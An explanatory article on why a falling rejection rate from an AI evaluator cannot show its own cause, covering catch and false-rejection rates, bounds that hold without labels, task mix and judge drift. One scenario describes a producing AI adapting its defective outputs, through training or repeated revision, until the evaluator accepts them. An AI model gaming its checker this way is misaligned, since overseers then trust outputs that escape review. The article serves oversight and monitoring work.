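# Interpreting falling rejection rates from an AI evaluator

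## What a rejection rate measures and why it cannot explain its own fall

An AI evaluator is a model that inspects outputs, usually from other AI systems, and may reject them. These outputs might be computer code, answers to questions, or messages to customers. Most current evaluators are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and many research papers call them "LLM judges". An evaluator's rejection rate is the share of submitted outputs that it rejects in a given period.

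Many organisations let the evaluator reject an output but not give final approval. The AI company Anthropic runs a code reviewer on nearly every change its engineers propose. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that looks for bugs in each change and posts what it finds, while a human decides whether to approve. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, says that these findings do not block a change by default. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* explains that an engineer can choose to block changes based on the number of severe findings, while the person who owns the code still decides whether to approve them.

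Maintainers of the Linux kernel argued publicly over the same division of powers. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced an AI reviewer that reads every patch, or proposed change, sent to the kernel's main mailing list. Two months later, Sashiko attached a "Reviewed-by" tag to a patch it had found no fault in. Reviewers use that tag to state their opinion that a patch is fit for the kernel, and Kozlowski objected in *Stop false review statements* (2026) that a tool cannot make such a statement. Greg KH pointed out in *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) that the kernel's older "Reported-by" tag, which tools do use, only shows that a problem exists. Gushchin paused the new tags. Kozlowski then proposed reserving "Reviewed-by" for "a person with known identity". In the thread *Clarify that "reviewer" is a person*, Carvalho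 Chehab (2026) endorsed the wording and Corbet (2026) applied it on 25 May.

A rejection points to a fault that someone can check, while a pass shows only that the evaluator found none. A falling rejection rate therefore means that a larger share of outputs is receiving the less informative verdict.

Overseers, the people who answer for the outputs, watch the rejection rate because they can get it quickly and easily from verdicts that are already logged. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, lists allow and deny rates among the metrics that come with its AI guards, which screen requests to a model. The rate also determines how much work the producing system must redo and how much goes on to the human approvers. When it falls, somebody will want to conclude that the producing system has improved, and perhaps that the approvers can look less closely. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in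 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warn that improvements measured by an LLM judge may reflect the judge's errors instead of a gain in the model.

### The quantities behind the rate

A defective output is one that deserves rejection by the standard the overseers care about, whatever the evaluator's verdict. Every other output is sound. Four shares describe how an evaluator and a stream of outputs meet:

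- The **defect rate** (d) is the share of submitted outputs that are defective.
- The **catch rate** (s) is the share of defective outputs that the evaluator rejects.
- The **false rejection rate** (f) is the share of sound outputs that the evaluator rejects.
- The **escape rate** is the share of accepted outputs that are defective.

For example, an evaluator might receive 1,000 outputs in a month, with d = 20%, s = 80% and f = 5%. It rejects 160 of the 200 defective outputs and accepts the other 40. It also rejects 40 of the 800 sound outputs and accepts the other 760. Its rejection rate is therefore 20% (200 of 1,000), and its escape rate is 5%, because 40 of the 800 outputs it accepted are defective.

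Statisticians call s the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on how to compare LLM judges, recommends this pair because both numbers stay stable when the proportion of good and bad items changes. Precision, here the share of rejected outputs that are defective, changes with that proportion. In the example, 40 of the 200 rejections are false, or 20%. If the defect rate drops to 8% and s and f stay the same, the evaluator rejects 64 defective outputs and 46 sound ones, and 42% of its rejections are false. A colleague who reads only the rejections would think the evaluator had become much worse, although f is 5% in both months.

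This stability holds when only the proportion of defective outputs changes. If the kinds of defects change, s can shift while the evaluator's model, instructions and threshold stay the same.

The overall rejection rate has no such stability, because it depends on what people send in. Anthropic reports that its reviewer finds problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. It also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That last figure is a share of findings, so it does not measure f, which is a share of sound changes.

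### What "without ground truth" can mean

An overseer can compute the rejection rate from the log alone. To compute the other four shares, the overseer also needs labels, meaning trusted judgements on whether outputs are defective. When people say they have no ground truth, they may mean that labels are costly, late, disputed or unobtainable, which are different problems.

Cost is usually the reason humans don't check every item. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, note that when LLMs write large numbers of new questions and answers, humans can't feasibly check every pair. A person could still label any one pair, so an overseer with a modest budget can have a sample labeled.

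Software bugs are usually found late. The developers of Sashiko tested it on 1,000 past kernel changes tagged as fixes for earlier bugs, and it found 53.6% of those bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. This measured catch rate is useful, but it covers only bugs that somebody has since found and fixed. The true catch rate over all defects could be higher or lower. Such a figure would also arrive too late for an overseer assessing this month's patches. In the project's README, as recorded in a fork of the code, the developers call the false alarm rate "harder to measure" and put it within a 20% range after limited manual review.

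Labels can also be plentiful and disputed. In the argument over Sashiko's tags, Kozlowski put the tool's false positives at roughly 80–90%. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, answered that of the findings he had seen roughly 80–90% were true. Both men gave an impression and not a count, and since they look after different parts of the kernel both could be describing their own mail accurately. (Both figures are again shares of findings, so even a settled dispute would leave f open.)

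Some outputs are impossible to label, such as strategic advice that the recipient did not follow or work that no available checker is competent to judge.

### The formula

The rejection rate has a simple anatomy. Every rejected output is either defective or sound. Defective outputs make up a share d of the stream, and the evaluator rejects a share s of them, which contributes d·s. Sound outputs make up the remaining 1 − d, and the evaluator rejects a share f of those, which contributes (1 − d)·f. Hence

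r = d·s + (1 − d)·f.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used this relation in 1978 to correct disease counts from imperfect screening tests. The same correction works for an AI evaluator if there are labels for estimating s and f. Lee and colleagues write the relation for the share of outputs that a judge marks correct, as do Chen, Lu and colleagues.

Rewriting the formula as r = f + d·(s − f) shows how much r changes with each quantity. With the example's values, r falls by 0.75 points when the defect rate falls by one point, by 0.2 points when the catch rate does, and by 0.8 points when the false rejection rate does. So when fewer than half of outputs are defective, r responds more to how the evaluator treats sound outputs than to how it treats defective ones, which is probably not what most people expect when they look at the graph.

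In the example, r and d are both 20% by coincidence. In every 100 outputs submitted, the evaluator misses 4 defective ones and wrongly rejects 4 sound ones, so the two errors cancel. Lee and colleagues show that any imperfect judge has one such crossing point. Their judge misses 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so its raw score matches the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. The score overstates accuracy below that point and understates it above. An overseer who finds the rejection rate about equal to the defect rate in one month therefore learns little about any other month.

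### One fall, three causes

Suppose the rejection rate in the example falls from 20% to 11%. The table gives three explanations, with counts per 1,000 submitted outputs.

| | Start | A: better outputs | B: more lenient evaluator | C: adapted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect rate d | 20% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Catch rate s | 80% | 80% | 45% | 35% |
| False rejection rate f | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
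| Defective outputs rejected | 160 | 64 | 90 | 70 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 40 | 46 | 20 | 40 |
| **Rejection rate r** | **20%** | **11%** | **11%** | **11%** |
| Defective outputs accepted | 40 | 16 | 110 | 130 |
| **Escape rate** | **5%** | **1.8%** | **12.4%** | **14.6%** |

Under cause A, the producing system has improved. It makes fewer than half as many defective outputs as before, the evaluator works as it did, and a smaller share of the outputs that reach the human approvers are defective.

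Under cause B, the outputs stay the same, but the evaluator changes and now rejects less of everything. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog an AI reviewer that checks every code change inside the company, and says that practical considerations in deployment led it towards "high-signal settings". If an operator sets an evaluator to report only the findings it is most confident in, f should fall, and s will probably fall too.

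Under cause C the evaluator is unchanged and would give the same verdict on every old output, but the outputs are different. As many are defective as before, but the defective ones now have more of the features this evaluator accepts, perhaps because the producing system was trained against its verdicts or revised its work until it passed. The catch rate falls to 35%, and the evaluator rejects sound outputs as often as before.

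Approvers receive 890 outputs per 1,000 in all three cases, up from 800. Of these, 16 are defective under A and 130 under C, which is more than three times the number at the start. An overseer who reduced human review because the rejection rate fell would be right under A, but under C would be removing the last safeguard when it was most needed.

Real falls may well combine these causes. If d drops to 14%, s to 60% and f to 3%, the rejection rate again comes to 11%. The producing system has improved by nearly a third, but the escape rate has risen from 5% to 6.3% because the lower catch rate more than offsets the gain. An improvement in the outputs overall therefore does not show that the accepted outputs improved.

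Even if the evaluator had stopped rejecting sound outputs, which would be good news, that alone could not explain the whole fall in the rejection rate. These false rejections made up only 4 of the original 20 percentage points, so if f had gone to zero with d and s unchanged, r would have fallen only to 16%.

### What the rate allows when there are no labels

If nothing limits s and f, r = 11% gives no information about the defect rate. An evaluator that rejects 11% of defective outputs and 11% of sound ones produces r = 11% whether none, half or all of the outputs are defective. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, in general, the true rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 100% without some restriction that separates the evaluator's behaviour on the two classes.

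Assuming only that the evaluator is better than a lottery does not narrow the range. The three economists found that it stays at 0 to 100% under weak assumptions of this sort, such as that the evaluator rejects defective items at least as often as sound ones. A lottery meets that assumption, since it rejects both at the same rate. Requiring the evaluator to reject defective items strictly more often does not help by itself, because s can be slightly above 11% and f slightly below.

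Numerical limits do help. Solving the formula for the defect rate gives

d = (r − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the overseers can defend the claim that s lies between 35% and 90% and f between 0 and 5%. The defect rate is lowest, at (11 − 5) / (90 − 5) or about 7%, if the evaluator catches the most defects and wrongly rejects the most sound outputs, since then fewer rejections reflect defects and fewer defects escape. It is highest, at 11 / 35 or about 31%, if the evaluator misses the most defects and never rejects a sound output. The escape rate could be anything from 0.8% to 23%. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give similar bounds for cases where only a minimum for s and a maximum for f are known. With 35% and 5%, these bounds run from 6.3% to 31.4%, so the 90% ceiling on s adds little. They also prove that for yes-or-no verdicts such bounds are the tightest the assumptions allow, so further analysis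 of the same log cannot narrow them.

In the earlier month, when r was 20%, the same limits give a defect rate between 18% and 57%. This range overlaps with the later month's, so the defect rate could have risen from 20% to 31% while the rejection rate fell by nearly half.

The overlap would disappear if somebody could also guarantee that the catch rate in the later month was above about 62%. The defect rate in that month could then be at most 17.6%, the lowest value possible for the earlier month, so the fall would establish that the outputs had improved. Much of the disagreement over a falling rate is therefore about whether anyone can vouch for the catch rate, s, on the defective outputs that the producing system makes now.

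### The argument and the replies to it

Set out in steps, the case against reading a cause off the rate is short:

1. For each period, the log supplies one number, r.
2. That number depends on three unknown quantities, d, s and f.
3. Nothing outside the log limits how the three may have moved.
4. Therefore a fall in r is compatible with a defect rate that fell, stayed level or rose.

The first two steps are a definition and a piece of algebra, so the third is the one to challenge. In practice it is rarely strictly true, because engineers know things about their systems. They may know, for instance, that the evaluator's model, instructions and threshold have not changed. If its verdicts on given outputs are also unchanged, cause B is excluded. Cause C is still possible, because s is a share of the current defective outputs, and these may have changed. An audit that established the starting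 values of d, s and f last spring has the same weakness, because any use of it today assumes that s and f have not changed since.

A steady decline in the rejection rate does not by itself show that the producing system is doing better work. Suppose the rate falls by exactly one point a week for nine weeks, from 20% to 11%. Under cause A, the defect rate drops by 1.33 points a week. Under B, the catch rate drops by 3.9 points a week and the false rejection rate by 0.28. Under C, the catch rate drops by 5 points a week. All three produce the same straight line. Each of the nine new observations adds three unknowns: that week's defect rate, s and f. The trend is informative only if we assume that s and f stayed constant, which is the point in dispute. The smoothness of the decline does not favour improvement either, since a producing system can adapt to an evaluator as gradually as it can learn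 to do better work.

An evaluator may judge millions of outputs, and this volume makes the estimate of r very precise. With 10,000 outputs, chance moves an 11% rate by up to about 0.6 points either way, at the usual 95% level. With a million, it moves the rate by up to 0.06 points. But the range of defect rates from 7% to 31% was calculated as if r were known perfectly, so more unlabelled verdicts cannot narrow it. Chen, Lu and colleagues show that unlabelled verdicts, however many there are, pin down only one combination of d, s and f, namely r. Lee and colleagues find that as the unlabelled data grow without limit, the remaining uncertainty depends only on the number of labelled examples.

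Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove an impossibility theorem on this point. If a statistical method produces an interval that contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however the evaluator errs, then at every sample size that interval must be a useless 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Collecting more verdicts per output does not help. The proof covers both repeated questions to one model and panels of several models, whose errors may be correlated because the models share training data.

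Causes A, B and C, as the table specifies them, all predict a rate of 11%, so by Bayes' rule the fall does not change the odds among them. An overseer may still have good reason to favour cause A, for example if the producing system has just been upgraded and improvement was already the most likely explanation. If she thought A three times as likely as C before the fall, she should still think so afterwards, but because of what she knew about the upgrade.

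## Better outputs and easier work

Cause A in the example is a lower defect rate. For overseers, a producing system has improved if it makes fewer defective outputs on the same kind of task. The kind of task matters because the defect rate of a whole stream also falls when people send easier tasks or fewer risky requests, or when the system retries failed tasks less often.

Rejection rates can depend heavily on the kind of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by AI agents. Project maintainers merged, or accepted, 84% of the documentation changes, 64% of the bug fixes and 55% of the performance improvements. At those rates, if an agent went from an even split between documentation and bug fixes to nine documentation changes for every fix, its unmerged share would drop from 26% to 18% with no change in the agent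 or the reviewers.

*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers 7,156 pull requests, finds that acceptance rates differ by up to 29 points between task types. The acceptance rate of one agent, Devin, rose by 0.77% a week over 32 weeks, while other agents' rates stayed level. Devin may well have improved, but its users may also have learned to give it the tasks it does well. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at the trend within each task type.

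### A fall without improvement

The evaluator in the running example catches 80% of defective outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are 500 documentation changes, 4% of them defective, and 500 bug fixes, 36% of them defective. The evaluator then rejects 8% of the documentation changes and 32% of the bug fixes, or 20% overall. The table compares that month with three possible later ones.

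| | Start | Better outputs | Easier work | Easier work, worse fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation submitted | 500 | 500 | 875 | 900 |
| Documentation rejected | 40 (8%) | 31 (6.2%) | 70 (8%) | 72 (8%) |
| Fixes submitted | 500 | 500 | 125 | 100 |
| Fixes rejected | 160 (32%) | 79 (15.8%) | 40 (32%) | 38 (38%) |
| **Rejection rate** | **20%** | **11%** | **11%** | **11%** |
| **Rejection rate at the starting mix** | **20%** | **11%** | **20%** | **23%** |

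In the "easier work" month, the system is as good at each kind of task as it was at the start, but the overall defect rate is 8% and the overall escape rate is 1.8%, the same as under cause A. If nobody had recorded the task types, even a trusted label on every output would not be enough to distinguish the two causes.

The fall is real in one sense, because the approvers receive fewer defective outputs in that month. But it gives them no reason to read any particular bug fix less carefully, since 10.6% of the fixes that the evaluator accepts are defective, the same as at the start. The benefit also lasts only while the work stays easy.

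In the "easier work, worse fixes" case, the system has become worse at fixing bugs (44% of its fixes are defective, up from 36%) and no better at documentation, yet the rejection rate still falls to 11%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, found a large example in 71,677 pull requests from six agents. Maintainers merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had a line crediting a co-author and 77.5% of those without it, a difference of 21.8 points. When OpenAI's Codex is excluded, the pull requests with the line have the higher merge rate, by 23.7 points. Codex wrote half of the pull requests, rarely added the line, and had 82.9% of its work accepted.

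A filter placed ahead of the evaluator can lower the rejection rate, just as easier tasks can. If a company starts running automated tests before evaluation, many broken changes never reach the evaluator, and the rejection rate falls even though the producing system writes the same code as before.

Repeat attempts affect the rate through what the log counts. Suppose the evaluator rejects 160 of 1,000 first attempts, the system tries each of those tasks once more, and the evaluator rejects 72 of the second attempts. Over all attempts the rejection rate is 20% (232 of 1,160). If the operator switches retries off, it becomes 16%. If the log keeps only the last verdict on each task, it is 7.2%. The first attempts are identical in all three cases, so a comparison limited to first attempts avoids the problem. (Retrying until something passes can also select for defects that the evaluator misses,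 which belongs with cause C.)

### Holding the mix fixed

The last row of the table uses direct standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between countries with young and old populations. The analyst chooses a fixed share w for each task type and averages the rejection rates of the types with those shares:

standardised rate = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

With half the weight on each type, as at the start, the standardised rate is (8% + 32%) / 2 = 20% for "easier work" and (8% + 38%) / 2 = 23% for "easier work, worse fixes". If the rates within the types don't change, the standardised rate doesn't change either, whatever mix of types people submit.

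*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) applies the same formula to models that control robots, where groups of test runs contain different proportions of "pick" and "place" tasks. The weights come from each benchmark's list of tasks, with place tasks making up 6.1% of one benchmark and 23.1% of the other. They are therefore the same for every model, however many trials of each task the testers ran. An overseer can do something similar by fixing the weights before looking at the new month's verdicts.

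Standardisation makes the rate somewhat less precise. In the "worse fixes" month, only 100 bug fixes carry half the weight, so the 3-point rise has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way and could be chance. But the margin is narrow enough to rule out a real fall of 9 points, the size of the fall in the unadjusted rate. When some types improve and others get worse, the choice of weights can decide whether the standardised rate goes up or down, so it is better to report the types separately.

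A harder problem is that standardisation removes only the differences somebody has recorded. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent. Those with the co-author line had a merge rate 41.9 percentage points higher than those without. The gap was 35.4 points within the same repository, and 24.1 after also adjusting for the number of commits (saved steps in the work). It disappeared among pull requests with more than one commit. An analyst who had stopped after the first or second adjustment would have reported a large effect. This month's "bug fixes" may likewise be simpler than last month's in some way that nobody recorded.

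The table also assumes that the evaluator makes errors at the same rate on easy and hard tasks, which is probably too simple. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models wrongly rejected correct answers less often on easier problems, but their catch rates showed no consistent trend with difficulty. The models often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves, and on hard problems 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained an error in the checker's own solution. Easier work can therefore lower the rejection rate both by reducing defects and by reducing false rejections.

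### Outcomes outside the evaluator

If outputs have really improved, the gain should appear in results the evaluator has no part in, such as later reversals, complaints, failed tests and incidents. Suppose one in ten accepted defective outputs leads somebody to undo the work within a month. In the running example, reversals per 10,000 submitted outputs would then fall from 40 to 16 under cause A, but rise to 110 under B or 130 under C. Because reversals fall under A and rise under B and C, even a crude outcome measure can help distinguish A from the other two. Easier work also reduces reversals, so the overseer has to compare outcomes within task types too.

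He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, tracked such outcomes at a software company that had told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that the merge rate is little evidence of quality, since the review that decides what gets merged had also changed.

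They therefore looked at what happened after the merge. The share of pull requests that undo earlier work declined slightly over the period. In their model of how AI use affects each developer, these reversals grew 1.4-fold by April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. Developers were also 5.3 points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change labelled as AI-written than after merging other changes. But they were 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature too, which defects would not explain. These developers seem to have been doing more work in general, rather than especially more repairs.

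He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. A tripling of accepted defects, as under cause C, would probably have shown up in the reversals. A smaller decline might have gone unnoticed, because growing volume dilutes the share of reversals and the company may have put the AI label on safer changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, which is less reassuring, but we can't tell from the data whether they repaired old defects or new ones.

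Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, instead traced individual changes, looking for later fixes to 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents in popular open-source projects. Of the 4,505 they could follow for a full 30 days, 22.9% had a later bug fix that touched one of the same files, but only 4.5% had a fix that human annotators or an LLM judge confirmed as repairing that particular change. The odds of needing a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for human changes in the same projects over the same period.

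The fivefold gap between 22.9% and 4.5% comes entirely from the definition of a fix, so an overseer who compares two months must use the same definition for both. Human checkers agreed with 54 of the 60 positive verdicts they checked from the LLM judge, which is good. But an overseer who copies the method should not use the evaluator under examination as the judge, because the outcome measure may then share the evaluator's blind spots.

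Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, a change with ten times as many commits before merging had 6.1 times the odds of a confirmed fix afterwards. An acceptance rate alone counts a change that passed after many commits the same as one that passed after only a few.

Half of the fixes made within 30 days came after the first week, so last week's outputs will look better than last quarter's unless the overseer compares both at the same age. The search missed fixes made after 30 days, in other files or as part of larger changes, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues treat their rates as minimums.

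Changes in rare outcomes are hard to detect without a large sample. An overseer needs about 2,500 accepted outputs in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in confirmed fixes from 4.5% to 3%. Serious incidents are even harder to measure. If none of the 890 outputs accepted in a month causes one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300. Complaints and reversals also depend on somebody noticing the defect, which may take a long time if the defect is subtle.

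### How improvement changes the remaining errors

Defects seem to become subtler as producing systems improve. When Zhou and colleagues had a fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B, check wrong answers in mathematics, it caught 68% of those written by a weaker model and 17% of those written by a stronger one. The weaker models' mistakes often included visible slips such as self-contradictions, while the stronger models tended to reason consistently from an early mistake. If the catch rate fell that much while a system cut its defect rate from 20% to 8%, the evaluator would accept about as many defective outputs as before (66 per 1,000 outputs, compared with 64). The experiment compared different models rather than successive versions of one, so the size of the drop may not carry over. But real improvement can produce some of cause C even when no one trains the system against the evaluator.

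Improvement also lowers the share of rejections that are correct, from 80% to 58% in the running example. In general, that share is

d·s / (d·s + (1 − d)·f).

If the defect rate fell to 2%, lower than under cause A, only a quarter of rejections would be correct. If there were no defective outputs, the evaluator would still wrongly reject 5% of outputs.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured a similar effect in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers. The label on each photograph serves as the evaluator, because a classifier counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label. Human relabelling shows that 11.1% of the labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels is 28% among the photographs that one older classifier fails, and 61% among the 1,892 that all 66 classifiers fail. Photographs that all 66 classifiers fail are not quite the same as the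 failures of one improving system, but the share of mistaken failures grows as expected from the arithmetic.

Coding benchmarks are a closer case, with automated tests as the evaluator. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. The audit covered only problems the model often failed, so the figures do not measure how much rarer such flaws are in the rest of the benchmark.

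On a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Since models were failing fewer than 20% of all tasks, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked so little that incomplete work could pass, so results with a high pass rate can include mistaken acceptances as well as mistaken rejections.

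An overseer can have people re-examine a sample of the rejections to see whether the share that were correct has fallen. In the running example, that share starts at 80% and changes to 58% under cause A, 82% under B and 64% under C. A clear fall is evidence against a more lenient evaluator of the kind in column B, but telling A from C would take a very large sample because their shares are so close.

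Before anyone calculates the change, the engineers who deal with the rejections will notice that a growing share are mistaken, and they may reasonably ask for a less strict evaluator. If the operator then raises the threshold for a rejection, the rejection rate, which first fell because of cause A, will keep falling because of cause B.

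## Evaluator drift

An evaluator has drifted if it would give different verdicts today on the outputs it judged last quarter. The change can be deliberate, as when an operator raises the threshold for a rejection, or unintended.

A few verdicts will differ even if nothing has changed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which GPT models of the same version contradicted their own earlier answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that numerical noise in the computation changed 0.5–2.1% of decisions even with that randomness switched off.

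Random changes in verdicts tend to cancel out. If an evaluator rejects an output with probability p, then over two independent runs it is equally likely to reject and then accept the output as to accept and then reject it. Each has probability p(1 − p). Suppose 3% of the verdicts on 1,000 old outputs change at random. About 15 will change in each direction, and the rejection rate will stay nearly the same. If instead 100 outputs change from rejected to accepted and 10 change from accepted to rejected, the rate falls by 9 percentage points, which chance can't plausibly explain.

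A fixed bias isn't drift either. If an evaluator has always been too lenient with long answers, the bias lowers its catch rate s both this month and last. The rejection rate will then fall only if the outputs change, for instance by getting longer.

### A moved threshold or lost discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judges, splits a verdict into two steps. The evaluator first forms some degree of suspicion about an output, then rejects the output if the suspicion exceeds a threshold. In the simplest model, suspicion follows a bell curve among sound outputs and another of the same width, centred higher, among defective ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the evaluator discriminates. Its usual symbol is d′ ("d-prime"), which has nothing to do with the defect rate d. If z(p) is the point on a standard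 bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, then

d′ = z(s) − z(f) and threshold = −z(f),

with the threshold measured from the average sound output. The evaluator in the running example starts with s = 80% and f = 5%, so d′ = 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49. The table shows three kinds of drift that take its rejection rate from 20% to 11% while the defect rate stays at 20%.

| | Start | Higher threshold | Lost discrimination | Some of both (cause B) |
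|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.64 | 2.44 | 1.64 | 1.96 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.26 | 1.83 |
| Catch rate s | 80% | 52% | 35% | 45% |
| False rejection rate f | 5% | 0.7% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Rejection rate r** | **20%** | **11%** | **11%** | **11%** |
| Escape rate | 5% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

An evaluator whose threshold has risen still separates good outputs from bad as well as it did before, so the operator can correct the drift by lowering the threshold. Lost discrimination is harder to repair. With d′ at 1.26, the evaluator would have to reject about 34% of sound outputs to catch 80% of defects again.

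The "lost discrimination" column has the same s and f as cause C, in which the outputs adapted to an unchanged evaluator, so labels on this month's outputs can't distinguish the two. Rerunning the evaluator on old outputs would tell them apart, because its verdicts on those outputs change only if it has drifted.

A loss of discrimination can also raise the rejection rate. Researchers often measure the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves and call this distance the criterion, c. If c stays at its starting value of 0.40 while d′ falls to 1.5, s drops to 64%, f increases to 12% and the rejection rate rises to 23%. The rejection rate can therefore stay steady even when the evaluator has changed.

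### A new model or a new prompt

Many operators reach their evaluator's model over the internet, using a name that the provider can reassign to a newer version. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June 2023, to about the level of guessing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two recent tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. *MOSS* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring search and recommendation services, lists a silent change of judge as one of two long-term risks to that monitoring.

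Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, studied the effect of replacing the judge while keeping the same responses. They compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They tested the judges on four sets of human-labelled examples: 419 adversarial comparisons, 894 comparisons on general topics, 1,997 comparisons from a public chatbot contest and 200 graded technical answers. On the three sets of comparisons, they tested each step from one model to the next, 18 steps in all. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a reliable change in accuracy in only two steps. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up, which raised accuracy on the adversarial set from 46.3% to 61.7%. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the comparisons by more than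 2.2 points.

Upgrading from one MiniMax release to the next could still change a rejection rate. In the comparisons, the judge picks the better of two answers, which doesn't measure leniency. Two evaluators can also be equally accurate but differ greatly in leniency. The starting evaluator in the running example makes 80 errors per 1,000 outputs (40 missed defects and 40 false rejections), for an accuracy of 92%. An evaluator that catches 60% of defects and never rejects a sound output also makes 80 errors, but its rejection rate is 12% instead of 20%, and its escape rate is 9.1% instead of 5%.

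Replacing the evaluator can also change a bias that had been constant. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in the adversarial set, the smallest Qwen3 changed its verdict 32.0% of the time, while the MiniMax releases changed theirs between 11.7% and 14.7% of the time.

Editing the evaluator's prompt can have an even larger effect. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, from the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, examines eight saved outputs from Google's Gemini, which ChatGPT scored under three versions of the judging prompt. ChatGPT found a "hard break", a structural failure that earned a zero for structure, in all eight outputs under the original version but in none under the two later versions. The mean total score rose from 0 to 8 and then to the maximum of 10, although the outputs had not changed.

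Eight outputs from one pair of models show that such a jump is possible, but not how common it is. In the same project, the researchers also gave the systems that produced the outputs new instructions that only implied the required format. Hard breaks then rose from 8 to 34 of 48, and this time the outputs themselves had changed. A change in the judge and a change in the outputs would look alike on a chart of hard breaks, and the paper advises against pooling scores from different judge versions.

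Smaller edits can move the threshold too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI. Reversing the order of the two answer options shifted the criterion by 0.78 on average, and adding a sentence about how common AI texts were shifted it by 0.42. In both cases d′ changed by less than 0.2. The direction of the shifts varied. In the running example, a lenient shift of 0.78 would lower the rejection rate from 20% to 11%, which is the entire fall in the table. An engineer might not think to record such a small prompt edit. *Who Drifted* (2026), which tests methods for distinguishing a changed judge from a changed system, uses a stricter scoring prompt to imitate a silent update of this kind.

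### Other material in the context

An evaluator's verdict can depend on the other text in its context. To save money, operators often put many outputs into one request. Xie and Alanwar had five small open-weight models judge 2,000 social-media comments for harm, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. Google's Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches. IBM's Granite went from 59% to 43%. An overseer who did not know about the switch to batches would have seen rejections fall steeply, even though the comments were the same.

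These falls look like threshold shifts. Xie and Alanwar measured discrimination by the chance that a model rates a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, which does not depend on the threshold. It rose slightly for both models, from 0.827 to 0.835 and from 0.824 to 0.834. Anyone validating the change by this figure alone would have approved it.

The effect depends on the model and the task. A third model, GLM-4, flagged 48% of the comments either way. Three of four larger models flagged 9 to 17 points fewer in batches. Moving an item to a different batch changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and student answers, but only 2.9–3.9% in the easy task of deciding whether a review was favourable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a similar pattern when a judge checks several criteria at once instead of one by one. A model with 3 billion parameters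 became more permissive, while one with 20 billion changed much less.

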